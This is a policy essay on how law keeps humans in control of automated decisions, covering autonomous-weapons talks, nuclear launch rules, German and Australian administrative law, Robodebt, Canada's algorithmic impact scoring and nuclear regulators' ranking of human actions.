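With an ordinary guided missile, the crew selects a target, gets approval and fires. With a swarm that looks for tanks by itself, the crew releases the swarm before it selects a target, so the last human decision may come before the facts that determine whether the strike is lawful. In 2025 the chair asked delegates whether people can exercise control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

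The September report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without an operator's intervention, as quoted in Aurel Sari's analysis *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a United Nations transcript from the last hours of the talks, the chair explains that the related expression "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system picks among its members, the system counts as autonomous.

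The swarm may cross this line during an attack. The commander chose a formation, but once it breaks up, the drones must either identify which tanks belonged to it or attack any tank in the area, without a new human decision. A drafter could close this gap by requiring the drones to return or request new approval when the group no longer matches the one the commander approved. The directive comes close to this by requiring a weapon that can't keep to the commander's intentions to end the engagement or seek an operator's input. That clause helps only if she has stated her intentions precisely enough for software to check whether the weapon is following them.

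The ICRC's proposals focus on what the person deciding to attack can know. A civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the afternoon, so a decision to attack it quickly goes out of date, whereas a tank remains a military object. Restricting autonomous weapons to targets like tanks makes an early decision less dangerous, because fewer of the relevant facts can change after launch. People are the hardest case, since a soldier may be wounded or surrender while the weapon is in the air. The ICRC would therefore prohibit weapons that a person's presence can trigger.

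A human can abort an attack only while the connection to the weapon works. In 2025 Russia fielded the V2U, a drone that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can select and strike targets where jamming has cut off radio control. The December draft accepts self-destruction as an alternative to deactivation, so a weapon could comply even if its operators can't contact it. Self-destruction limits how long a mistake can last, but it doesn't let an operator call off a strike when a child walks into view.

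The human's role can also change without any change to the weapon. Anduril, a US arms company, markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission with an operator on the loop. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. An army could drop that step by changing its operating procedure. The UN text avoids this problem by classifying systems by their capabilities, but it therefore covers a great deal. Sari points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, the component that identifies a target and the one that strikes it may vary with the circumstances, so it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination is the weapon system.

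In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (*Global Policy*, 2019), Merel Ekelhof argued that armed forces already divide control over targeting among many people. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb on coordinates that others chose may never see the target. In that case, a rule that requires only the pilot's consent protects little, and drafters would do better to specify what the planners must verify and pass on. Planners also need time to check. Oliverio reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) that critics told a hearing in Washington in September that this time may be disappearing.

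### The case against a fixed formula

Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, reported for Reuters that the United States and Russia maintain that existing law is sufficient. Russia's delegate told the September meeting that human control matters but that states should choose its "specific forms and methods". He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought these weapons could have significant advantages under the law of war. Austria replied that a mass of national interpretations would undermine that law. Russia's position makes compliance almost impossible to judge from outside, because each state would set its own standard and assess itself against it.

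Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase. The second point is a strong objection to a rule that someone must approve every shot, because a ship's missile defences couldn't operate under it. It is a much weaker objection to limits on targets, area and duration. A commander sets those before launch and can vary them between a ship at sea and a drone over a town. The US argument from context has the same weakness, because context may change which limits are right but doesn't justify omitting the duty to set them.

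The United States also objects to where such rules might lead. In 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one the year before. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US warning about an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

These objections prevailed in November 2026, when the convention's members met to decide what to do with the report. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots reported that 98 states supported a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision, which is one reason the talks have lasted so long. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a newsletter account sympathetic to a treaty, reports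 that by half past three on the last morning, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. States will now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but they have not settled its legal force. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to US and Russian opposition.

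### Nuclear launch

Rival powers have found it easier to agree on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was political and provided for no inspections. A month later, the annual US defence act made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's 2026 draft goes further and would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

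Rules that reserve nuclear launch decisions for a human can be brief for the same reason as California's health insurance law, which reserved an act that already belonged to a licensed doctor. In the United States, only the president can order a launch, and an elaborate procedure for authenticating the order existed long before modern AI. A launch is also a single, recognisable act, so governments do not have to work out how many launches one approval covers.

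The basis for the decision is much less settled. The Senate draft leaves out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. A president might also have only minutes to act on a warning produced by software. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a false alarm. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so a law that reserves only the launch decision for a human would allow software to replace him in assessing warnings.

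## Using legal discretion to identify matters that need judgment

Legislators who list the decisions reserved for humans have to think of each one. Administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, has a test that works for any decision. A machine may apply a rule that dictates the outcome, but a person must decide where the law leaves a choice, which lawyers call discretion. For example, if a statute sets the penalty for a late tax return at 50 euros, a machine may impose it. If the statute also says that the tax office may cancel the penalty, a person must decide whether to do so.

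This test saves regulators a lot of work, because words such as "must" and "may" in each statute already show where officials have a choice. As with a list, nobody has to estimate error rates. The test also covers uses of software that nobody foresaw. It can also be defended on democratic grounds, because a parliament that leaves a choice to an agency entrusts it to officials who answer to ministers and courts, and a software supplier doesn't answer to either in the same way.

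### Section 35a and the Australian principles

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". An official has a margin of assessment where courts accept the official's evaluation, for example of an exam answer, because they can't properly repeat it.

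Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, trace Section 35a to a tax reform. Parliament wanted tax offices to assess routine returns without an official, and it added similar clauses to the general and social codes to keep the three codes parallel. Under the tax clause, software may assess a return "provided there is no reason for the individual case to be processed by officials", so an unusual claim should reach a person even if the law dictates the result. Section 35a instead depends on whether the statute leaves discretion. The rule on broadcasting fees, in Gesetze Bayern's *Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, repeats that condition. The fee is a flat sum per home, so most notices need only an address and a multiplication.

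German authorities have barely used fully automated decisions, partly because the law is restrictive. Software that only makes recommendations faces few legal barriers. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that automation bias may lead officials who use it to stop exercising their legal discretion. Section 35a ensures that an official makes the discretionary decision, but it doesn't regulate what the official relies on.

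Australia's Administrative Review Council, which advised the government on administrative law, covered recommendations made by software as well as decisions. According to *Computer says no* (2017), an article in an Australian judicial journal, the council was one of the first bodies of its kind to examine automated government decisions. Under the 27 principles in its 2004 report, software that makes decisions by itself is generally suitable only where there is no discretion, and parliament should authorise its use by statute. Software may help an official exercise discretion, but it should not steer the official towards a particular outcome. That last principle is much stricter than German law, and a risk score beside an applicant's name would probably breach it.

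### Robodebt and the reforms that followed

The principles were guidance, and they did not prevent Robodebt, Australia's best-known failure of automated government. From 2015 to 2019 the welfare agency looked for people it had overpaid. Their entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight, but the software took a person's annual income from tax records and often divided it by 26. Someone who earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, and then claimed benefits while earning nothing, appeared to have earned 500 dollars every fortnight. Unless they could prove otherwise, often with old payslips, the agency demanded money back. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people.

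The discretion test would not have prevented this. Because income is a fact and an overpayment is a calculation, a human in theory had nothing to decide. The agency went wrong by treating an average as if it were the actual income figure that the law required.

In 2023, a royal commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations and business rules that independent experts could examine (recommendation 17.1). It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions (recommendation 17.2). The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on these ideas more than a year later, in late 2024, through *Use of automated decision-making by government*.

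Other changes have been smaller. Parliament revived the Administrative Review Council in 2024, after nearly a decade without it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for agencies, *Automated Decision-making* (2025), covers how to judge whether a decision is suitable for automation. Its first edition built on the council's 27 principles. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs. Disclosure would have helped Robodebt's victims understand what had happened, but it doesn't require a person to check the calculation.

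### A rent supplement, word by word

To apply the test, a drafter has to classify each element of a provision. The following provision is invented, but its parts are typical of benefits law.

> (1) A tenant who has lived in the district for twelve months and earns less than 1,400 euros a month is entitled to a rent supplement.
>
> (2) The supplement is half the amount by which her rent, so far as it is reasonable for her household, exceeds 30% of her earnings.
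>
> (3) A tenant must repay any supplement to which she was not entitled. In exceptional cases the agency may waive all or part of the debt.

| Words | Kind of element | Who decides under the test | Where lawyers would disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lived in the district for twelve months" | Fact to look up | Software, from the register | Whether five months away nursing a parent count |
| "earns less than 1,400 euros a month" | Fact to look up | Software, from payroll data | Which month counts if her earnings vary |
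| "her household" | Fact to look up | Software, from the register | Whether a partner who stays four nights a week belongs to it |
| "half the amount … exceeds 30%" | Calculation | Software | Little, once the inputs are settled |
| "reasonable" | Open term | A person, on a cautious reading | Whether an open term leaves a choice at all |
| "exceptional cases" | Open term | A person, on a cautious reading | Whether a debt caused by the agency's own mistake is exceptional |
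| "may waive all or part" | Free choice | A person | Whether the agency must consider a waiver before the tenant asks |

Suppose a tenant earns 1,200 euros a month and pays 700 euros in rent. Her rent exceeds 30 per cent of her earnings, which is 360 euros, by 340 euros, and she receives half of that excess, or 170 euros a month. If the agency considers only 600 euros of her rent reasonable, she receives 120 euros. The formula is the same in both cases, so the 50-euro difference comes from how the agency interprets the word "reasonable".

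A cautious drafter would require a person to decide what rent is "reasonable", but a German lawyer might object that this decision involves no discretion. German law treats most open terms as having one correct meaning in each case, which a court can check in full, and discretion exists only where several outcomes are lawful. Section 35a's exclusion of discretionary decisions would then not prevent software from deciding what rent is reasonable, and only the waiver would need a person. Other lawyers would reply that the section was meant for matters that computers can handle easily, and that deciding what is reasonable isn't one of them. (Real German benefits come under the social code, which has its own clause on automation.)

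The waiver is discretionary, but when an official should consider it is open to argument. The agency could have software send every demand for repayment and involve an official only if a tenant asks for a waiver, or it could have an official consider a waiver before any demand goes out. German courts treat an authority's failure to notice that it had discretion as an error in itself, which supports the second design. If the agency has 10,000 such debts a year and an official needs 20 minutes for each, the second design takes about 3,300 hours a year, or roughly two full-time posts. If only one tenant in twenty asks, the first design takes about 170 hours, but no official considers a waiver for tenants who don't know they can ask.

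Requiring a human decision can also hurt the person it is meant to protect. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid it, but the tax office later demanded the interest. The majority of the court sided with the office because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding on a waiver, so there was no decision for the taxpayer to rely on.

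### What an official must know before signing

Requiring an official to decide raises the question of what she must know. The United Kingdom's safeguards for solely automated decisions don't apply when a person is meaningfully involved, so they offer little help to someone whose case an official decided on a machine's advice. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) draws an answer from a case about grammar schools.

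In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, dropped its predecessor's plan to abolish selective schools. It then had only a few months to choose pupils for them, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan. He lost in the House of Lords. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed. The right question was whether it was unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew of the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils adequately without them.

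Huq applies this duty to inquire to officials who rely on AI. If a system materially influences a decision, he argues, the authority must examine the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much it must inquire depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. For the rent supplement, an official who accepts the software's advice that a case is not exceptional would need to know whether anyone had tested the software on unusual cases and whether it can read the tenant's letter of explanation.

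The duty to inquire is limited. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the court held that the authority itself decides how much to inquire. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not merely because more inquiry would have been sensible. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough for decisions in which AI plays a large part, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard can adapt, because once an authority relies substantially on a system, it needs information about that system to make a rational decision. A 2019 ruling supports his view, holding that the wider an authority's discretion is, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

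Craig's worry seems justified for ordinary cases. An authority could probably satisfy the lenient standard with a supplier's test report that no caseworker has read. A legislator who agrees with Huq's argument could write it into the rule and require that each official receive a short statement of what the system was tested on, how often it errs in cases like the one she is deciding, and what it cannot take into account. That would also spare a rejected tenant the need to prove irrationality in court.

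Ministers may soon face the Tameside problem when acting on advice from AI. In October 2026, *Whitehall 'exploring' using AI to help intervention decisions* (Peters, 2026) reported that the UK government was considering using AI to assess councils against the main risk indicators for intervention. On Huq's view, a minister who took over a council on the basis of such an assessment would have to know whether the system was fit to make it.

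### Thirty minutes for each rule

An agency has the most discretion when it writes or repeals rules, because it chooses the policy as well as how to apply it. In 2025 the US DOGE Service, a unit that the Trump administration set up to cut government, proposed using AI to help remove half of all federal regulations. Dooling reports in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand* that the plan would have used 7% of the human work otherwise needed, with lawyers spending 30 minutes on each proposed and final rule. She considers it absurd to suggest that this would be enough. According to Ascher and Lewis in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, the plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment.

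Dooling also argues that putting a person "in the loop" demotes that person from making a decision to checking one. Judges sometimes find that a view they held confidently "won't write", because its flaws appear only when they try to write out their reasons. An official who starts from a finished draft skips that test and tends to accept the draft's framing. Dooling therefore argues that an agency with a legal duty to give reasons may not outsource the writing of them, even if its staff edit the result. She doesn't expect cabinet secretaries to write rules themselves, since a rule is the product of the whole agency.

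Ascher and Lewis conclude more narrowly from existing law that an agency that rubber-stamps a model's output would risk losing in court, but one that did substantial work on it might not. US agencies must consider the relevant evidence and public comments and explain their choices, and courts have insisted that responsibility for policy remain with the agency "rather than the computer". Ascher and Lewis concede that the rubber-stamping scenario may be unrealistic. The large number of repeals that had been expected had not appeared when they wrote, and DOGE's former general counsel has said that agencies still need people to do substantial work after using AI.

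Dooling's ban on editing machine drafts would be hard to enforce, because nobody can tell from a finished text who wrote the first version. Her argument about writing is more useful for specifying the basis of a decision. A regulator could require officials to write down their own reasons before they see the machine's draft. Anyone reviewing the decision could then compare the two texts to see whether the official had formed an independent view.

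### Facts, guidance and language models

Finding facts often takes judgment, but the test treats it as mechanical. To decide whether the tenant's partner belongs to her household, someone has to weigh bank statements, neighbours' accounts and the couple's own explanation. In Michigan's MIDAS cases, whether a claimant meant to deceive was also a question of fact. A drafter could partly fix this with a rule that sends a case to a person whenever software infers a fact instead of retrieving it from a record. That rule would have caught Robodebt's income averaging. Sending only disputed facts to a person would have caught fewer errors, because many people paid without disputing the debt.

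Agencies can also remove discretion by writing guidance. If a circular says that rent above nine euros per square metre is not reasonable, software can apply that limit to thousands of tenants, and the agency saves money in the way Kaplow described for rules. It also treats tenants alike, which officials left to themselves often fail to do. But then nobody considers the tenant who pays more because she uses a wheelchair and needs a lift. English courts let an authority adopt a policy as long as it remains willing to listen to someone with something new to say. *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* similarly warns that although an algorithm does not itself exercise discretion, its use can restrict the discretion that the legislature expected officials to exercise.

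Guidance therefore moves the human decision to two other points, when someone chooses the limit and when someone hears tenants who say it shouldn't apply to them. A rule that covers only decisions in individual cases will miss the choice of limit, which affects far more people. If the agency leaves the limit to a contractor who configures the software, an engineer may make the most important choice in the scheme.

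Language models pose the most serious challenge to this test. The Australian council was writing about expert systems, which follow fixed if-then instructions and can't apply a word like "exceptional" until someone defines it. A current model can read the tenant's letter, compare her situation with earlier cases and draft a reasoned opinion, so the test can no longer rely on the claim that software can't handle open terms.

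In Austria, a person used to have to approve every formal administrative decision. On 23 September 2026, the lower house voted to let authorities issue written decisions fully automatically, using fixed rules or AI, according to *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026). The minister responsible for digitalisation gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples.

Bavaria, whose authorities follow the state's own procedure act, has gone further. The state government's bill, *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (2026), added a sentence to that act allowing fully automated decisions without either of section 35a's two conditions. The state parliament passed the bill on 2 December 2026. Antenne Bayern's *Was darf KI?* reports that, until then, an official had to make every discretionary decision. The government expects AI to decide faster and more consistently, and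 mentions simple building permits and event approvals. Its minister, Florian Herrmann, pointed out that courts also overturn decisions made by people. The Greens called the law a blank cheque and wanted people to keep deciding cases that need experience and tact. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that the Social Democrats predicted a flood of lawsuits, which would only move the bureaucracy into the courts.

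Herrmann is right that human discretion is fallible, and for market stalls a consistent machine may well be fairer than a tired official. The government's reassurance that people can still sue is less convincing, because a German court reviewing discretion checks whether the authority stayed within its legal limits and used its power for the proper purpose, not whether it chose the best lawful outcome. If software makes a choice within those limits, a person who is free to choose differently may never review it.

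The democratic argument for the test still holds, because a parliament can decide that accountable people should make certain choices. But Bavaria's parliament is equally democratic, and it decided otherwise. The test also treats all discretionary choices alike, so it gives no reason to spend more of an official's time on waiving a family's debt than on allocating a market stall.

### Prohibiting some machine judgments and regulating the rest

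In *Beyond the Iudex Threshold*, Albert and Brown (2024) draw the line according to how the machine works rather than what the statute says. Albert is chief privacy officer of the payroll company ADP, and Brown is a deputy attorney general of Nevada, though the article gives their personal views. A system crosses the "Iudex Threshold", named after the Latin word for a judge, when it learns and then makes judgments its designers did not anticipate. They argue that liability law works badly beyond this threshold, because the machine has no intent and its maker could not foresee what it would do.

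They propose banning the most dangerous judgments, such as drones killing targets identified without human intervention and governments using facial recognition to identify criminals. They would regulate everything else according to risk, above all the risk of unanticipated judgments. Human oversight would supplement both the bans and the risk-based rules. It would serve as the machine's "conscience", allowing a person to stop the system from breaking the law or violating social norms. A weapon should not fire without a human check. Mistakes in credit decisions are reversible, so a person could review a sample of those decisions afterwards.

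Albert and Brown also explain why a right to challenge decisions cannot replace oversight, which is directly relevant to Bavaria's reassurance. Some people, such as a pedestrian hit by an automated car, can't use the right in time, and some harms to society give no individual a case to bring.

Their threshold is difficult to use as a trigger. An inspector can read a statute to see whether it says "may", but she can't easily observe whether a model's judgment went beyond what its designers anticipated. Almost any system that learns from data will sometimes go beyond it. They also assert that machines can apply only the rules they are programmed with, which is a poor description of a language model interpreting "exceptional". The proposal to vary oversight by risk doesn't depend on either point, but it requires a way to compare risks, such as a wrongly refused loan against a wrongly refused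 benefit. Albert and Brown leave that comparison to legislators.

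## Ranking decisions by what is at stake

Ranking decisions by their consequences lets a regulator distinguish a decision about a family's debt from one about a market stall, which the discretion test can't do. Reviewers have limited time, and a rule that spreads it evenly leaves less for the people with the most to lose. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and employs ten reviewers, who together work about 16,000 hours. If they review every decision, they have less than ten minutes for each. If they review only the 10,000 where a mistake would do the most damage, they have more than an hour and a half for each, which is long enough to read the file and telephone the person concerned.

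A ranking can also cover software that did not exist when legislators wrote the rule. The EDPS's advice to match oversight to risk and the EU AI Act's category of high-risk systems rest on the same idea.

### How Canada turns answers into a level

Canada has unusually detailed rules for ranking decisions by what is at stake. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers any technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment in an administrative decision, one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by arguing, as a Californian employer might, that it did not rely "primarily" on the software. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 and, according to its *Progress on AI in government*, added more detailed questions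 to the questionnaire used for the ranking.

A department fills in that questionnaire when it starts to design a system and again before the system goes into use. It publishes the second set of answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* contains 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The data the system uses can add up to 55 points, its impact on people 52, the project 22, the system's capabilities 17, the algorithm 15 and the type of decision 8. A system scores higher if, for example, nobody can explain how its algorithm reaches a result.

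Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risk, such as whom it consulted, how it checked its data and how people can challenge a decision. If the department earns at least 80% of these points (62 or more), it deducts 15% from the risk score. The level depends on the resulting score as a percentage of 169.

| Level | Share of the maximum score | Typical impact on people | Who may make the final decision |
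|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, easily reversible, brief | Software alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible, short-term | Software alone |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse, possibly ongoing | A human |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | A human |

The descriptions of impact come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft that preceded the 2025 amendments. Like the 2023 directive, the draft requires a human decision at Levels III and IV but not at Levels I and II. Under the draft, people also check the quality of Level I and II systems and can override them. At Levels III and IV, they must review the system's output for "accuracy and appropriateness". The department's most senior official must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee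 of cabinet ministers, must approve a Level IV system.

A system with 95 risk points scores 56%, which puts it at Level III, so a person must make each final decision. If the department then earns 62 mitigation points, the score drops by 15% to 80.75 points, or 48%, and the software may decide alone. Careful preparation may make errors rarer, which would be a fair reason to spend less of a reviewer's time on them. But the discount is the same whether the preparation prevented errors or mainly protected privacy, and it does not help a person who is still wrongly refused.

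Adding up the answers also lets a low score in one area offset a high score in another. Full marks for impact and type of decision total 60 points, or 36% of the maximum, which is only Level II. A system with the gravest possible effects on people needs about 26 more points, from its data, its algorithm or the project around it, before the directive requires a human to decide. Grave decisions tend to use sensitive data, so many such systems will score those points, but a simple program that uses a few plain facts might not.

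### A study permit system

In November 2025, Canada's immigration department published an assessment of software that handles foreign students' applications to extend their study permits. Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) describes it as a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions such as whether the applicant's college is on the approved list. The software can find a routine applicant eligible, but it can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. It sends any file it can't approve to an officer. Officers also check each applicant for criminality and security risks and make the final decision on every file.

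The system has 58 risk points and 69 mitigation points. Since 69 is 90% of the mitigation maximum, the department may take the discount:

58 × 0.85 = 49.3, and 49.3 ÷ 169 = 29%

That makes it a Level II system. Without the discount it would be at 34%, still Level II. The department keeps an officer on each file, although the directive would let software decide alone at this level.

The assessment records that the system makes judgments involving discretion, that immigration attracts intense public scrutiny, and that the software processes every extension application made inside Canada. But the department called the impacts reversible, because a refused student has 90 days to reapply and can go to the Federal Court. Extensions took 162 days on average when the department published the assessment. A student who reapplies might therefore wait more than five months for a second answer, and an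 approval then would not restore a term she had missed.

To reduce automation bias, the department doesn't tell officers which rules the software applied or what it found in a file, so they can't copy its analysis. This conflicts with Huq's argument that officials who rely on a system need to know how well it works. The department would have to give them that information another way, perhaps by sharing the software's error rates but not its analysis of individual files.

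### Departments that score themselves

The department that wants a system also answers the questions that determine its level. It usually wants to start soon, and a lower level brings fewer obligations, so it has a reason to prefer low scores. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat makes this worse by telling departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. That is cautious for questions about mitigation, because the department earns no credit. But for questions about risk, a department that has never studied a possible harm can score better than one that has looked for it and found it.

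The Secretariat maintains the questionnaire and has also used it on a project of its own. The Government of Canada's open-data portal lists the Secretariat as publisher of a 2024 assessment of a pilot of Knockri, software for evaluating job candidates. The pilot scored 28 and was rated Level I. Candidates could ask for a different selection procedure or appeal the result, which supports a low score. But the directive requires no peer review at Level I, so the Secretariat used a test it wrote to rate its own hiring tool at a level where no outsider has to check the answers.

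Scores are also hard to compare over time. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a tool that picks which employment insurance claims officers should recalculate first scored 27 and was rated Level II. A similar tool scored 30 in another Government of Canada assessment but was rated only Level I, presumably because the departments used versions of the questionnaire with different maximum scores. The team in charge calls the questionnaire a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024).

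From Level II upwards, a department must consult at least one outside expert, or two at Level IV, and publish the review or a summary. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows academics, civil society researchers, vendors and staff of other government institutions to act as reviewers. The immigration department had data scientists from the foreign ministry review the work permit model described in IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, and their task included validating the department's self-assessment. Such a review is a real check, but it is required only if the department has scored itself at Level II or above, and a reviewer from another department has no power to change the level.

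Publication is probably the strongest argument for the Canadian scheme. Anyone can read a department's answers and dispute them, which customers of most employers or insurers cannot do. Even if a department answers honestly, its score may measure the wrong thing. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a face recognition system whose accuracy differs by no more than 10% between older white men and young Black women. That figure measures the quality of service, but not the distress of someone the system repeatedly misrecognises or any income she loses.

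AIGS Canada, a non-profit concerned with AI governance, wants much stronger safeguards for advanced systems. Its *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls for continuous monitoring and for protections comparable to those in aviation and nuclear power.

### How nuclear regulators rank human actions

Automatic equipment does much of the emergency work in a nuclear power plant, but safety also depends on certain actions by operators, such as starting a pump by hand. A company that runs a plant sometimes wants to change these actions. *Proposed Approach for Reviewing Changes to Risk-Important Human Actions* (Higgins and O'Hara, 2000) singles out proposals to replace an automatic action with a manual one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must then judge whether people can perform the new action reliably, but it doesn't have the staff to examine every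 change in depth.

The NRC's *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (NUREG-1764) ranks human actions so that the most important get the closest review. The latest revision on the NRC's website is from 2007. The NRC uses the ranking only to decide how thoroughly to examine an action, but the method can also be used to decide whether a person or a machine should perform it.

The method starts from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the plant that estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core. Analysts calculate the risk as it stands, then again on the assumption that operators always fail at the action, and again on the assumption that they never do. Suppose the baseline risk is 1 in 100,000 a year. It rises to 1 in 10,000 if the action always fails, and falls to 0.8 in 100,000 if it never fails. Two measures follow:

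- Risk achievement worth is the risk if the action always fails, divided by the baseline risk. Here it is (1 in 10,000) ÷ (1 in 100,000) = 10.
- Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the baseline risk that would disappear if the action never failed. Here it is (1 − 0.8) ÷ 1 = 20%.

The first measure shows how heavily the plant depends on its operators, and the second shows how much safer it would be if they never failed. The two can differ widely. In this example the operators fail about once in every 46 attempts. If they failed only once in 10,000, and the baseline and worst case stayed the same, the first measure would still be 10 but the second would drop to about 0.1%. Removing the operators would then be reckless, even though training them further would make the plant hardly any safer.

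Regulators can use the first measure even though nobody knows exactly how often people fail at a task they seldom perform. The NRC sets the probability of failure to 1 and looks at what happens. A regulator of automated decisions could likewise assume that every reviewer approves everything, and then estimate how much harm would result.

NRC staff next adjust the ranking for factors the model can't represent, such as how well the control room's design supports the task. For an action in the top group, they examine staffing, training, procedures, screen design and tests with operators, among other things. They examine fewer of these, and less closely, for the middle group, and may do no further human factors review for the bottom group. The company often calculates the risk first, much as a Canadian department does, but the NRC checks the calculation and makes its own generic estimate if the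 company supplies none.

Designers of new plants also use rankings. *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors* (2025) explains that they identify important human actions early so that they can make errors less likely and help staff notice and recover from those that still occur. A high rank therefore creates work for the designer as well as the operator. Canada's directive partly follows this approach by requiring more training at higher levels.

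### How bad an error is and how much a person changes

Canada's questionnaire mostly measures how much harm a system could do, and none of its levels depends on an estimate of how many errors a human decision would prevent. The nuclear measures have to start from that estimate because a damaged core is equally bad whichever action led to it, so the severity of the outcome can't be used to distinguish the actions.

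The two approaches can rank the same decisions differently. In the following example, which uses invented figures, a benefits and housing agency has a person review 1,000 software decisions of each type, and she never overturns a correct one.

| Decision | Harm per error (euros) | Software errors per 1,000 | Errors she catches | Harm avoided (euros) | Rank by harm per error | Rank by harm avoided |
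|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evict a tenant | 20,000 | 10 | 1 | 20,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Refuse a disability allowance | 8,000 | 50 | 20 | 160,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Stop a payment after a missed appointment | 600 | 100 | 80 | 48,000 | 3 | 2 |
| Fine someone for a late form | 50 | 20 | 10 | 500 | 4 | 4 |

A wrongful eviction does the most harm, but the reviewer catches only one eviction error in ten, perhaps because her file contains the same mistaken rent records that the software used. She catches a much larger share of the errors about missed appointments, since a single hospital letter often settles the matter. Accounting for her time changes the order again. If an eviction file takes her half an hour, an allowance file an hour and a missed appointment three minutes, each hour she spends on missed appointments avoids 960 euros of harm, compared with 160 for allowances and 40 for evictions.

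The reviewer's poor record on evictions does not justify letting software evict people by itself, because that record reflects the information she has, which the agency can change. If it sent her the tenant's bank receipts and she caught eight errors instead of one, reviewing evictions would avoid as much harm as reviewing allowances. A legislator may also want a person to decide on evictions for reasons of dignity or accountability, which don't depend on how many mistakes the reviewer finds. Severity is also easier to establish in advance than the number of errors reviewers catch, which an agency can learn only by testing them on cases with known answers.

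Ranking by severity alone, however, can put a reviewer where she changes nothing, and everyone involved may then believe that the tenants are protected. It is better to use severity to determine which decisions need protection and the second ranking to choose the form of protection. If a decision is grave and a reviewer makes little difference, the regulator should require better evidence, a hearing or better software before relying on her approval.

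### Rights, money and rare disasters

Any single ranking needs a common scale, and some harms don't share one. Canada's questionnaire adds up points for effects on rights, dignity, health, money and the environment, which treats these harms as interchangeable. People disagree about whether a day of wrongful detention is worse than losing 5,000 euros, and whoever assigns the points implicitly decides the question.

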